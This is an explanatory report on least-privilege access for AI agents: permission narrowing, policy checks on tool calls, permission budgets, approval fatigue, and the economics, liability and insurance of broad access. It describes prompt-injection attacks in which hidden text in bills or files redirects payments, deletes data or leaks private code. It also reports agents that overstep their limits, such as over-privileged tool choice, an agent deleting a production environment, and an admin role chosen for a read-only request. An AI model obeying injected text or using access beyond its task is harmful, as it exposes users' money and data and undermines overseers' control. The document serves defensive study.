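The simplest method is to have a language model read the user's request and choose the relevant tools before the agent starts. An attacker's text in an email or web page cannot affect the choice, because the agent has not read it yet. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated published results for this method on 76 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the data an agent's tools return. The agent used an early version of GPT-4o.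 With this method, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time, and the agent completed 69.7% of tasks when nobody attacked it, about the same as the 67.1% with no defence. A program that tried to detect injected instructions limited attack success to 7.9%, but cut completed tasks to 42.1%.

That is a good result for a measure that takes so little effort. Its weakness is that the user and the attacker may need the same tool. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the agent needs the payment tool, and an attacker can try to redirect the payment with an instruction hidden in the bill.

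Noyan trained a classifier, a much smaller model, for the same job. His September 2026 evaluation used 600 office requests from an invented company with six departments. Each request was labelled with the permissions it required, out of 15. He trained the classifier on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100. For each permission, the classifier estimates the probability that the task needs it. The agent receives the permission only if its department may hold it and the probability reaches a threshold, which is 0.8 for the riskiest permissions, 0.6 for the middle group and 0.4 for the safest. An estimate of 0.7 would be enough for a permission in the middle group but not for reading the company database, which is in the riskiest group.

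This arrangement removed 84.4% of the risk-weighted permissions, but 23 of the 100 tasks lost at least one permission they needed, 21 of them because of the classifier. An office that gave its agent 50 such tasks a day could expect about a dozen to fail or need someone's help. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must wrongly restrict fewer than 10% of tasks, and that on average at least 90% of its grants of each permission must be necessary. No setting he tried met both conditions.

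Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model given only six examples in its prompt, withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 42%. The classifier's figures at comparable settings were 21% and 23%. Noyan prefers the classifier for security, because an attacker can exploit an unnecessary permission but not a missing one. A firm that had to deal with the interruptions caused by missing permissions might prefer Haiku.

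Noyan also tested fixed rules that forbid dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading uploaded files and sending web requests. The rules made no difference behind the classifier, because it never granted a forbidden pair. When he removed the classifier and relied on department limits, the rules cut three departments' risk-weighted permissions by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. In the data department, 28 of 90 tasks lost web access because the agent was also allowed to read uploaded files, although none of the 28 required reading one. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only when the agent tries to use both, but has not tested this.

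Noyan ran no attacks, so none of these figures measures how often attacks were prevented. A system that granted no access would score 100% on his main measure. An attacker who could alter the request itself could make the classifier grant too much access.

### Checking each call

Software can also decide at the moment of each call, when it knows the exact arguments. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, the model proposes a call and declares a purpose from a fixed list. A policy engine, an ordinary program outside the model, then checks seven conditions:

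- Nobody has suspended the agent.
- The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
- Sensitive arguments have support from a trusted source.
- The policy allows the declared purpose.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already holds any permissions this one depends on.
- The new permission would not complete a forbidden combination.

If the call passes, the engine signs a short-lived token for that action, and a second program verifies the token before forwarding the call to the tool. Every timed check took less than a fifth of a millisecond, so the delay is not a serious drawback.

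The check on arguments guards against the hidden instruction in the bill. The engine rejects the payment if the attacker's account number appears only in the bill, but would allow it if the user had typed the same number in her request. The engine doesn't have to recognise malicious text, but someone must correctly label which sources the agent may trust.

They tested the system with two models on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a similar benchmark:

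| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without the system | Successful attacks with it | Fewer ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3 of 97 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7 of 97 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 2 of 51 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 1 of 51 |

The reduction in successful attacks is large and consistent. The downside is less certain, since it was measured on a handful of tasks with one run of each test. Both results may also overstate how well the system would work in practice. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote each AgentDojo policy from descriptions of the benchmark's own tools and tasks, though they fixed the rules before testing and wrote none for particular attacks. A firm has to write its rules without seeing the requests its agent will receive. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real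 attacker could study the policy and look for gaps. The attacks that still worked against GPT-4o either targeted the agent's written answer, which the system does not check, or used arguments and data fields that the policy did not cover.

The amount of useful work lost depends on who writes the rules. In a rival system, *Progent* (2025), a language model writes them from the user's request and updates them as the agent works. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% in its own revised evaluation on AgentDojo, while ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.4% to 76.3%. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent, it completed 68.0% of ordinary tasks, about 13 percentage points fewer than the same model without a defence. They say its rules often blocked legitimate tool-call arguments that the model had not predicted. Updating the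 rules during a task should help with that, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that an update may loosen them after the model reads hostile text.

People also make mistakes when they write rules. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built a tool that checks a policy before anyone uses it. In their own customer-service policy, it found that no agent could delete a customer's record, because one rule required a second permission alongside the permission to delete, and another forbade holding both.

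A wrong refusal can also affect later tasks. Under the system's default settings, an agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and each refusal multiplies the score by 0.7. Each normal action then closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The sample rule for sending money requires a score of at least 0.8. One refusal lowers a new agent's score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal actions before it can send money again.

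### Making privilege a cost

Elastic least privilege, a proposal by Parkinson and colleagues, would let an agent see, while it is still planning, how much of a limited budget its permissions would use. The agent has a small set of permanent permissions and may borrow others from a wider set that its owner has approved. A ceiling rules out certain permissions and combinations. Each borrowed permission expires, after 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing in their example, and uses up the budget while the agent holds it. The budget refills slowly, and the agent can save some by returning a permission early. If the budget runs out, the software that issues credentials withdraws all borrowed permissions.

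The cost per minute is

s × (the sum of h × w over all borrowed permissions)

The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The factor s depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination. The paper's example forbids combining untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to publish or change things, which is nearly the same as Willison's three elements. The factor s is 1.5 when the session has one of the three and 3 when it has two. The issuing software refuses the third whatever the budget, even if the agent has returned the earlier permissions, because the agent may still have the data in its context.

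In their worked example, a coding agent has a budget of 600 units. To fix a failing build, it borrows permission to read the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute. It then borrows permission to write as well, holds both for another six minutes at a total of 14 units a minute, and returns them. The job costs 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240 and let the agent change the code for more than three times as long.

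Later, the agent follows a planted instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. It borrows access to one private project after another, and the charge against its budget rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. It gets into eight projects, but its budget won't cover a ninth. The ceiling blocks its attempts to publish, so the budget only limits how much private code it sees.

This is a simulation with numbers chosen to illustrate the idea, and it did not test a real agent. But Parkinson and colleagues also prove a limit on borrowed access. If nobody adds to the budget, the sum of each borrowed permission's weight times the minutes the agent holds it cannot exceed the starting budget plus the refill. With their starting budget of 600 units and refill of 5 units a minute, the limit over an hour is 900. An agent can still disclose a file in seconds, so if misuse of a power cannot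 be undone, they would put that power under the ceiling or require approval for each use.

The ceiling also blocks legitimate work. A programmer who wants the agent to move private code into a public project would first need either the owner's approval for an exception or a trusted way to remove anything confidential from the code.

### Whether agents choose the narrower tool

Showing agents a downside helps only if it changes what they do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, the 544-scenario test of tool choice mentioned earlier. Each scenario offers six tools, any of which can do the job. In one, the agent must record an employee's new manager. Three tools go through the ordinary personnel process, and the other three bypass it, for example by writing directly to the employee database. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with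 a temporary error, such as service maintenance.

Small models did worst. Qwen3-8B used a more powerful tool too early in 64.9% of scenarios, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in fewer than 10%. Failed attempts with ordinary tools mattered more than the models' initial preference. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five scenarios, but turned to one in 13 scenarios after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

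Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its use of over-privileged tools. After this training, one small model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of over-privileged tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at over-privileged tool use worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with little loss on general tests.

In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran all 544 scenarios on eight models to see whether labels would be enough. They added a short note to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". They also tested an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after a failure. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model that improved most:

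| What the model received | Powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Powerful tool at any point | Job done without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone halved early use of the powerful tools, but mostly by delaying it. The model tried the three ordinary tools, each of which failed once, and then used a powerful one, although retrying any ordinary tool would have worked. ToolPrivBench's original measure does not count this delayed use. By that measure, Kimi K2.5's baseline rate was 18.0%, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios.

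The content of the labels mattered. Notes of the same length about each tool's response time never reduced early use and sometimes increased it. Labels with 30% of the costs replaced by random numbers still worked fairly well on the two smaller models that received them. A label is only text in the prompt, so it has to come from a source that an attacker can't edit.

Avoiding powerful tools can also leave tasks unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one early in only 1.5% of scenarios, but it completed the task in 19.9%. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. That is safe, but a user who wanted the record changed would still have to change it themselves. The instruction raised its completion rate to 32.0% because it retried more often.

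The benchmark makes every ordinary tool fail at first, which must be rare in practice. When the ordinary tools worked, two Qwen models used powerful tools in only 8% and 6% of scenarios, down from 70% and 88%. The tools were also simulated, and none of the eight models is among the newest. The evidence supports adding both labels and an instruction, since they take little effort, but even with the best combination, Qwen3.5-397B still used unnecessary authority in two out of every five scenarios. If a tool's misuse would be serious, removing it is much more reliable than asking the agent not to use it.

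### What narrowing cannot do

Every method that derives permissions from a request depends on the request being clear. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that people struggle to give good instructions even in programming and law, where they are trying to be precise. A manager who tells the support agent to "sort out Maria's complaint" might mean a refund, a replacement or an apology. If the software assumes she means an apology, it will withhold the refund tool, which the agent may need. To allow for every reading, it would have to grant nearly every permission. The software could ask the manager what she meant, but she delegated the job partly to avoid such questions.

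Some jobs need broad authority. An agent that moves a company to a new database has to read and write every record, and one that restores systems after an attack may have to replace passwords and change who can log in. Least privilege permits this because the task requires it. The owner can still limit how long the access lasts, have the agent work on a copy first, or split the job so that no single agent can both delete the old database and approve the new one. Rescorla describes the underlying trade-off, in which the capabilities that make an agent more useful also make it more dangerous.

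A permitted action can also be wrong. The refund agent could stay within every limit and still pay Maria $40 for a kettle that works perfectly. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks on tool calls, reports more serious examples from the AgentDojo benchmark. In the banking tasks, no attack counted as a success, but some payments requested by injected text still went through to payees the user already knew. In nine cases in the office tasks, one model carried out deletions that an attacker had ordered. In a travel task, the same model emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, and the written policy did not forbid it.

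These cases also show that an attack rate of 0% on a benchmark does not mean that an agent did no harm. AgentDojo's attack rate measures how often the attacker achieved a particular goal, so a payment to the wrong supplier can cost the user money without raising it.

### Temporary access, approval and delay

Other safeguards can limit the harm that remains after the owner has narrowed the agent's permissions.

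Just-in-time access limits how long an agent holds a permission. Microsoft recommends that an agent keep one stable identity with minimal permissions and receive more only for the duration of a particular job. It also warns that temporary access with no expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. Just-in-time access works best against stolen keys and errors in unrelated tasks, because the permission usually isn't there to misuse. It protects less against prompt injection, because an agent reads hostile text while it is working, when it holds the permissions for the job.

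Human approval can catch a permitted but mistaken action if the person checks it. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but frequent requests encourage the inattention described earlier, so it helps to ask less often. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, about 0.8% appeared irreversible. If a firm's agents were similar, asking only about those calls would produce about 8 requests per 1,000. Someone would have to decide beforehand which calls count as irreversible, and a mistake would let a dangerous call through without review.

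Microsoft suggests requiring extra approval before an agent deletes data, exports it or changes permissions. Parkinson and colleagues would build the request shown to the reviewer from facts held by trusted software, such as the original task and the permissions involved, because an injected instruction could control the agent's explanation. In the refund case, the shop's software should show a supervisor the order, the price and earlier refunds alongside whatever the agent writes about Maria's complaint.

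Delaying an action helps when a mistake becomes obvious soon afterwards. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours before it permanently deletes a volume. A shop could similarly hold large refunds until the next morning and cancel any that look wrong, though honest customers would have to wait too. Neither a delay nor a backup can undo a leak, so an agent that handles private data needs tighter limits on reading and sending than one whose worst mistake is a deletion.

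Microsoft also advises firms to practise shutting an agent down, including disabling its identity, replacing its credentials and reversing its changes. Firms can then find out whether anyone knows everywhere the agent's credentials work.

### Official guidance

Researchers, AI companies and government bodies met in Singapore in May 2026 and afterwards published a consensus on AI safety, with ten principles for managing agents. The first, least privilege, is that an agent should have no more capability than its current task and context require, and that the limits should change as the task does. An agent should need explicit authorisation for wider access, rather than inheriting it from permissions set at installation. It should also run in isolation, where it can't reach the rest of the machine.

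The consensus is that companies that build agents should tie permissions to the current task and check each tool call before it runs. Firms that use agents should decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and cloud providers should supply isolated places to run the agents. This division of work matters most for open-source agents such as OpenClaw, because their developers can't control how people install them.

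National bodies give similar advice. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tells developers to limit the tools available to each agent and to enforce those limits through authentication and authorisation. Draft guidance from the country's cybersecurity agency advises setting privileges separately for each agent in a system. China's industry ministry recommends least privilege and says agents should not have administrator rights. In the United States, the standards institute NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation have worked with outside organisations on graded levels of trust for agents' tools. The security nonprofit OWASP also recommends limiting how fast an agent can call tools and watching for attempts to bypass its permissions.

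So far, least privilege for agents is mostly recommended, not legally required. Australia and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, which is stricter than most such guidance and would rule out many of the uses for which firms buy agents. Under least privilege more broadly, each firm decides how many interrupted tasks it will accept to limit the damage an agent can do.

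## Why organisations grant broad access anyway

Many firms accept a good deal of risk to keep interruptions few, and their reasons are often sound.

### The case for broad access

People buy an agent largely because it can handle steps that nobody listed in advance. An engineer who asks an agent why an online shop's checkout fails at night can't say which systems it will need. The agent may start with the error logs, then check the database settings, and finally trace the fault to a supplier's expired certificate. If every step needs a new permission, the agent has to wait for someone who can grant it. Sandboxing has a similar drawback because someone must configure each new capability, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "safe but high-maintenance".

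Approvals also take time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who said that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". An engineer who answered 50 prompts a day and lost 30 seconds to each would lose 25 minutes a day, or 100 hours over a 240-day working year. At $100 an hour, that would cost the firm $10,000 a year per engineer.

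People may also finish more work when agents interrupt them less. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a mode in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Among business customers who have adopted it, people using the mode submit about 25% more code changes. These users may already have been more productive, and Anthropic sells the product, but even a 5% gain would be valuable to a firm with hundreds of engineers.

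Supporters of broad access can also point out that most actions do little harm if they go wrong. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's earlier study appeared irreversible. Strict controls may backfire. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards switching off the checks altogether.

These arguments justify broad access to things the firm can restore, preferably in an isolated environment. They do much less to justify a standing permission to delete backups or appoint administrators. An agent seldom needs such a permission, and its misuse may be impossible to undo. Many developers seem to make roughly the same distinction. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 98.1% were more comfortable granting read-only access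 and 82.2% were more willing to grant access in an isolated environment. But 56.1% would never grant root access, which gives full control of a machine, and 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data.

### Copied accounts and leftover permissions

Many agents get access that nobody chose for them. According to Security Buzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance*, most organisations give an agent a copy of a person's permissions, which is quick because the employee's role already exists and is known to work. The article cites a 2026 study of 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions by Oso and Cyera, two companies that sell access and data security products. Over 90 days, 96% of the permissions went unused, and even the workers who used some used only 17% of what they had. An agent with a copy of such an account starts with many permissions that the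 employee wasn't using.

Security Buzz also reports that in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated a production environment while fixing a minor bug, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said the AI was not at fault, but the two could both have contributed, since the agent could delete the environment only because it had the access to do so.

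Firms also add permissions more readily than they remove them, because a missing permission stops work immediately and someone complains. An unnecessary one causes no visible trouble, and whoever removes it may get the blame if something breaks. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says that firms plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better but rarely do (quoted in Zorz, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 2026).

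Some permissions outlast the project they were granted for. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 68% of organisations reviewed their agents' permissions but only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security, which sells identity software, commissioned the survey.

Agents doing administrative work can also grant more access than is needed. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and auto mode caught the mismatch.

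### Approval fatigue and product defaults

Prompting a person before each action should let them stop a bad one. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate proves little by itself, because most of the actions are probably safe.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

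Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed, so a person and the automated check together would have caught 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a firm's engineers would. But engineers' accounts of their own habits are not very reliable either. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they took more care when checking requests to write, delete or gain privileges, but 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver some work and shipped it without reading anything.

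Users tired of permission prompts may also allow an action permanently, since that is the easiest way to stop the prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that these "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which is almost as broad as allowing every command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

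*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval contributed to the incident in 80 of 290 reports. In 31 reports, some of which may be among those 80, users had approved a command without enough information to judge its effect. For example, a prompt to run a set-up script shows the script's name but not what the script will do.

Writing rules in advance may not solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote blocked less overreach than either individual approvals or automated review.

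Defaults matter because few people change them, as the GitHub workflows showed. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The change lets an agent work for longer without a person's approval, using the same credentials as before. But auto mode ignores the rules that grant the broadest permissions and is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to outsiders, so it restricts the agent more for anyone who would otherwise have switched off every check.

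Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

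### Pressure to move quickly

Suppose one software company lets its agents deploy repairs overnight, while its rival's agents have to wait until morning for approval. Customers notice the faster repairs but can't see the extra risk. Both companies might prefer a rule that made everyone wait, but neither wants to be the only one that waits.

Surveys find this kind of pressure inside firms. According to Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), 67% of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. *Delinea Report Finds 90% of Organizations Pressure Security Teams* (Ordman, 2026) reports that 90% of organisations press security staff to loosen identity controls for AI. Trend Micro and Delinea both sell security products, and neither figure shows how much of the pressure comes from competitors.

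The people who worry most about access often don't decide whether to deploy an agent. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that chief information or technology officers approve 54.5% of agent deployments. The head of security has that authority in only 15.8% of organisations.

### What the firm gains and what others lose

Even a firm that resisted all these pressures might grant too much access, because it doesn't bear all of the possible loss.

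A company is deciding whether to give its agent a standing permission to change a production system. The permission is worth $40,000 a year, roughly the cost of the time four engineers would otherwise spend answering the agent's approval prompts. Each year, the permission has a 0.1% chance of leading to a disaster that would cost the company $20 million and cost its customers and other outsiders $100 million.

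| Yearly amount | For the company | For everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the permission | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected loss | 0.1% × $20 million = $20,000 | 0.1% × $120 million = $120,000 |
| Net result | Gain of $20,000 | Loss of $80,000 |

The company gains by granting the permission, but society loses. Refusing is better for society if the yearly chance of disaster is above about 0.033%, but the company would refuse only if it were above 0.2%. Between those probabilities, even a well-informed and entirely rational company would grant a permission that leaves society worse off.

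Companies won't quickly learn from experience that they have made this mistake. At a 0.1% yearly chance, about 99% of such companies would go ten years without a disaster, and most would reasonably conclude that the permission was safe. A single company would also struggle to tell whether its risk was 0.1% or 0.02%.

The company could also grant the permission with a safeguard, such as approval through a separate account. Suppose the safeguard cost $20,000 a year and cut the chance of disaster to 0.01%. Society would then gain $8,000 a year from the permission, after paying for the safeguard. But the company's own gain would fall from $20,000 to $18,000, so it would rather grant the permission without the safeguard.

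The model leaves out any benefit to outsiders. If the company's customers gained more than $80,000 a year from faster repairs, granting the permission without a safeguard would be good for society overall. The gap in the example also depends heavily on how much of the loss falls on others. It would disappear if the agent could damage only its owner's files, and it could be much larger if the agent could publish software to other firms' machines.

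### Whether liability closes the gap

If the company had to compensate outsiders, it would count their losses as its own. In the example, without the safeguard, it would refuse the permission if it expected to pay more than 20% of the $100 million. If it expected to pay the full amount, it would buy the safeguard and grant the permission.

Liability is a weaker deterrent when the company can't pay for all the harm. If it had only $30 million in assets, its own expected loss could not exceed $30,000 a year, even if a court held it responsible for everything, so it would still gain by granting the permission. Small firms with access to many customers' systems are the most obvious problem.

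Nandakumara told Zorz that courts and regulators have consistently held firms accountable for the agents they deploy. He works for a security vendor, but the best-known ruling supports him. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The ruling settled the principle, but the award of about C$800 gave large firms little financial reason to change.

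The harder cases involve outsiders who have no contract with the firm. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for lost business when nobody has suffered injury or property damage. Much of the $100 million in the example could be lost business. Apparently, no major ruling has made a firm pay outsiders for the damage an over-privileged agent did.

British and Australian financial regulators also expect a named person to be accountable for what AI does, according to Nandakumara. Security chiefs already worry about their own liability for agents, according to a survey of 600 of them by the security vendor Trellix, described in Pogorelec's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). That worry could make them more cautious, but most of them are not the ones who approve deployments.

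Elsewhere, responsibility is often unclear. In ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026*, 20% of respondents did not know who in their organisation would be responsible if AI caused serious harm. ISACA is a professional association for auditors and security staff, so it has less to gain from alarming results than most sponsors of such polls.

### Insurance and customers' reviews

An insurer could close part of the gap by charging more for dangerous permissions. If the company in the example were fully liable, a fair premium for the permission without the safeguard would be about $120,000 a year, and the company would refuse the permission or buy the safeguard. But a flat premium can strengthen the incentive to grant dangerous permissions. If a policy covered the company's own $20 million loss at the same price with or without the permission, the company's gain from granting it would double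 to $40,000.

After ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020, many insurers changed their customers' habits by requiring a second login step before they would sell cyber insurance. To set similar requirements for AI agents, insurers would have to know which permissions cause losses, and they have little claims history to learn from.

So far, insurers seem to be excluding AI risk more often than pricing it. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, the exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Many other policies don't mention AI at all. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described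 a divided market with no clear standard, where such policies could lead to disputed claims.

An exclusion makes the company bear its own loss again, but the company in the example was already bearing that loss when it decided to grant the permission. The exclusion would restrain a company more if it were fully liable to outsiders and knew about the exclusion, though many companies may not know. Erin Kenneally told Hinton, for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026), that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it, and that most companies have not bought separate cover. Her company, DLTASKOP, wants to sell insurers the evidence they would need to price AI risk, so it benefits if people believe insurers lack that evidence.

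Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that agents are raising new questions for insurers that have spent years defining a hack. An agent that deletes its owner's database with a valid credential may not fit such a definition. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), a start-up called Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block harmful calls and insure the remaining risk. An insurer that can see an agent's calls could base premiums on what the agent can actually access, but one start-up is weak evidence that insurers generally will do so.

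A large customer can also demand narrower access before it signs a contract. Suppose the company earns $500,000 a year from one customer, and granting the permission creates a 5% chance of failing that customer's security review. The expected cost is $25,000 a year, which turns the company's $20,000 gain into a $5,000 loss. The review protects outsiders only if the customer asks about the agent's permissions and checks the answer.

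Businesses commonly send suppliers security questionnaires, but there is little public evidence on whether these cover agents or change the access suppliers grant them. Many suppliers would struggle to answer detailed questions. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that 46% of the organisations in one survey could not easily produce a complete record of an agent's actions over 30 days.

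### What organisations say they do

Two surveys from 2026 have produced much-quoted figures on agents' access, and both lose something in the retelling.

One survey is usually summarised as finding that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action. Zorz reported it on 22 October. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, identifies the original as an Illumio report based on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. Illumio sells software that limits which parts of a network can connect to each other, so the findings favour its product.

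The 70% said AI now decides or acts by itself in matters where, a year earlier, they would have wanted a person to approve first. Respondents could say yes on the basis of one minor kind of decision, so the figure shows that practice has changed but not by how much. The 49% figure is more troubling given that 84% in the same survey claimed they could see how AI accesses their data and systems. Many firms apparently have a general view of their agents but could not reconstruct exactly what one had done.

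Illumio also found that 69% of respondents thought limiting AI's access mattered more than predicting every threat, yet only 25% named an explicit list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls. Some of the others may have such a list but not rank it in their top two.

The other survey appears in *Agents Without Guardrails*, which the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) published in August 2026. EMA prepared it for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents and the interfaces they use. EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Some of the organisations were only evaluating agents.

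Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 94% of respondents were confident that their agents do not have more access than they need. SecurityInfoWatch adds that this includes people with only moderate confidence. People often misquote the 94% as being confident that their agents stay in scope, and contrast them with 65% who had seen agents exceed it. According to TechInformed, the 65% combines 29% who reported a measurable effect on the organisation and 36% who reported a near miss.

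Both answers can be true, because an agent with only the permissions it needs can still use one in a way nobody intended. The confidence contrasts more sharply with another result from the same survey, in which only 33% said they give agents least-privilege access. Most of the rest rely on broad standing permissions, so much of the confidence seems misplaced. Cequence also says that organisations had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and that many of these had left working credentials behind.

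With 202 respondents, the 65% figure would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points if the sample were random, which it probably was not. Other surveys asked different questions but got broadly similar results. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that Token Security commissioned, 65% reported at least one agent-related incident in the past year, though the matching figure is partly a coincidence. In a separate Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 8% said their agents never exceed their intended permissions.

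Few surveys cover what agents can change. Netskope (2026), another security vendor, found that agents could write to collaboration tools at 53% of organisations, to email at 40%, to code repositories at 25% and to identity providers at 8%. Write access to identity providers may matter most, because many other systems rely on them.

### Whether economic gain keeps widening access

Stix and colleagues predict that economic and strategic incentives will keep widening AI systems' access, and that this will lead to the "state of vulnerability" described earlier unless people manage it deliberately.

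Illumio's 70% supports the prediction fairly directly, because the question was about change over the past year. In the same survey, 56% were willing to accept more cyber risk than a year earlier, and 47% of that group let AI act autonomously in production. Of all respondents, 26% were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a larger survey, in which more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. The growth of broad permission rules in Claude Code also supports the prediction, and users' settings are better evidence than their opinions.

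Other surveys suggest more caution. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in October that 77% of companies hesitated to let AI act without human approval. According to Fortune (2025), 43% of 603 business and technology leaders surveyed in July 2025 trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and another 39% restricted them to supervised or noncore work. In ISACA's poll, 36% said people approve most AI actions beforehand.

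Security concerns have also slowed some projects. According to 24x7, the access-management company Apono found that 98% of security leaders had seen such concerns delay agent projects, reduce their scope or add reviews. In a survey by the software vendor AvePoint, nearly nine in ten companies had delayed AI deployments, by almost six months on average, according to SecureWorld's *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says*.

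Most of this caution is compatible with the prediction. A firm that hesitates for six months and then grants the access has still widened it, and low trust in July 2025 doesn't show whether trust has since risen or fallen. Firms that reduced an agent's scope are better evidence against the prediction, but Apono's figure combines them with firms that reported delays or extra reviews, so there could be few of them. Vendors also have reasons to publish both kinds of result, since either may help them sell security software.

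On balance, the evidence supports Stix and colleagues on ordinary business software, but it is much weaker for the high-stakes settings that worry them most. None of these surveys tracks the permissions agents hold in power grids, payment systems or defence, and an average across all companies would hardly change if a few operators of such systems granted far too much access.
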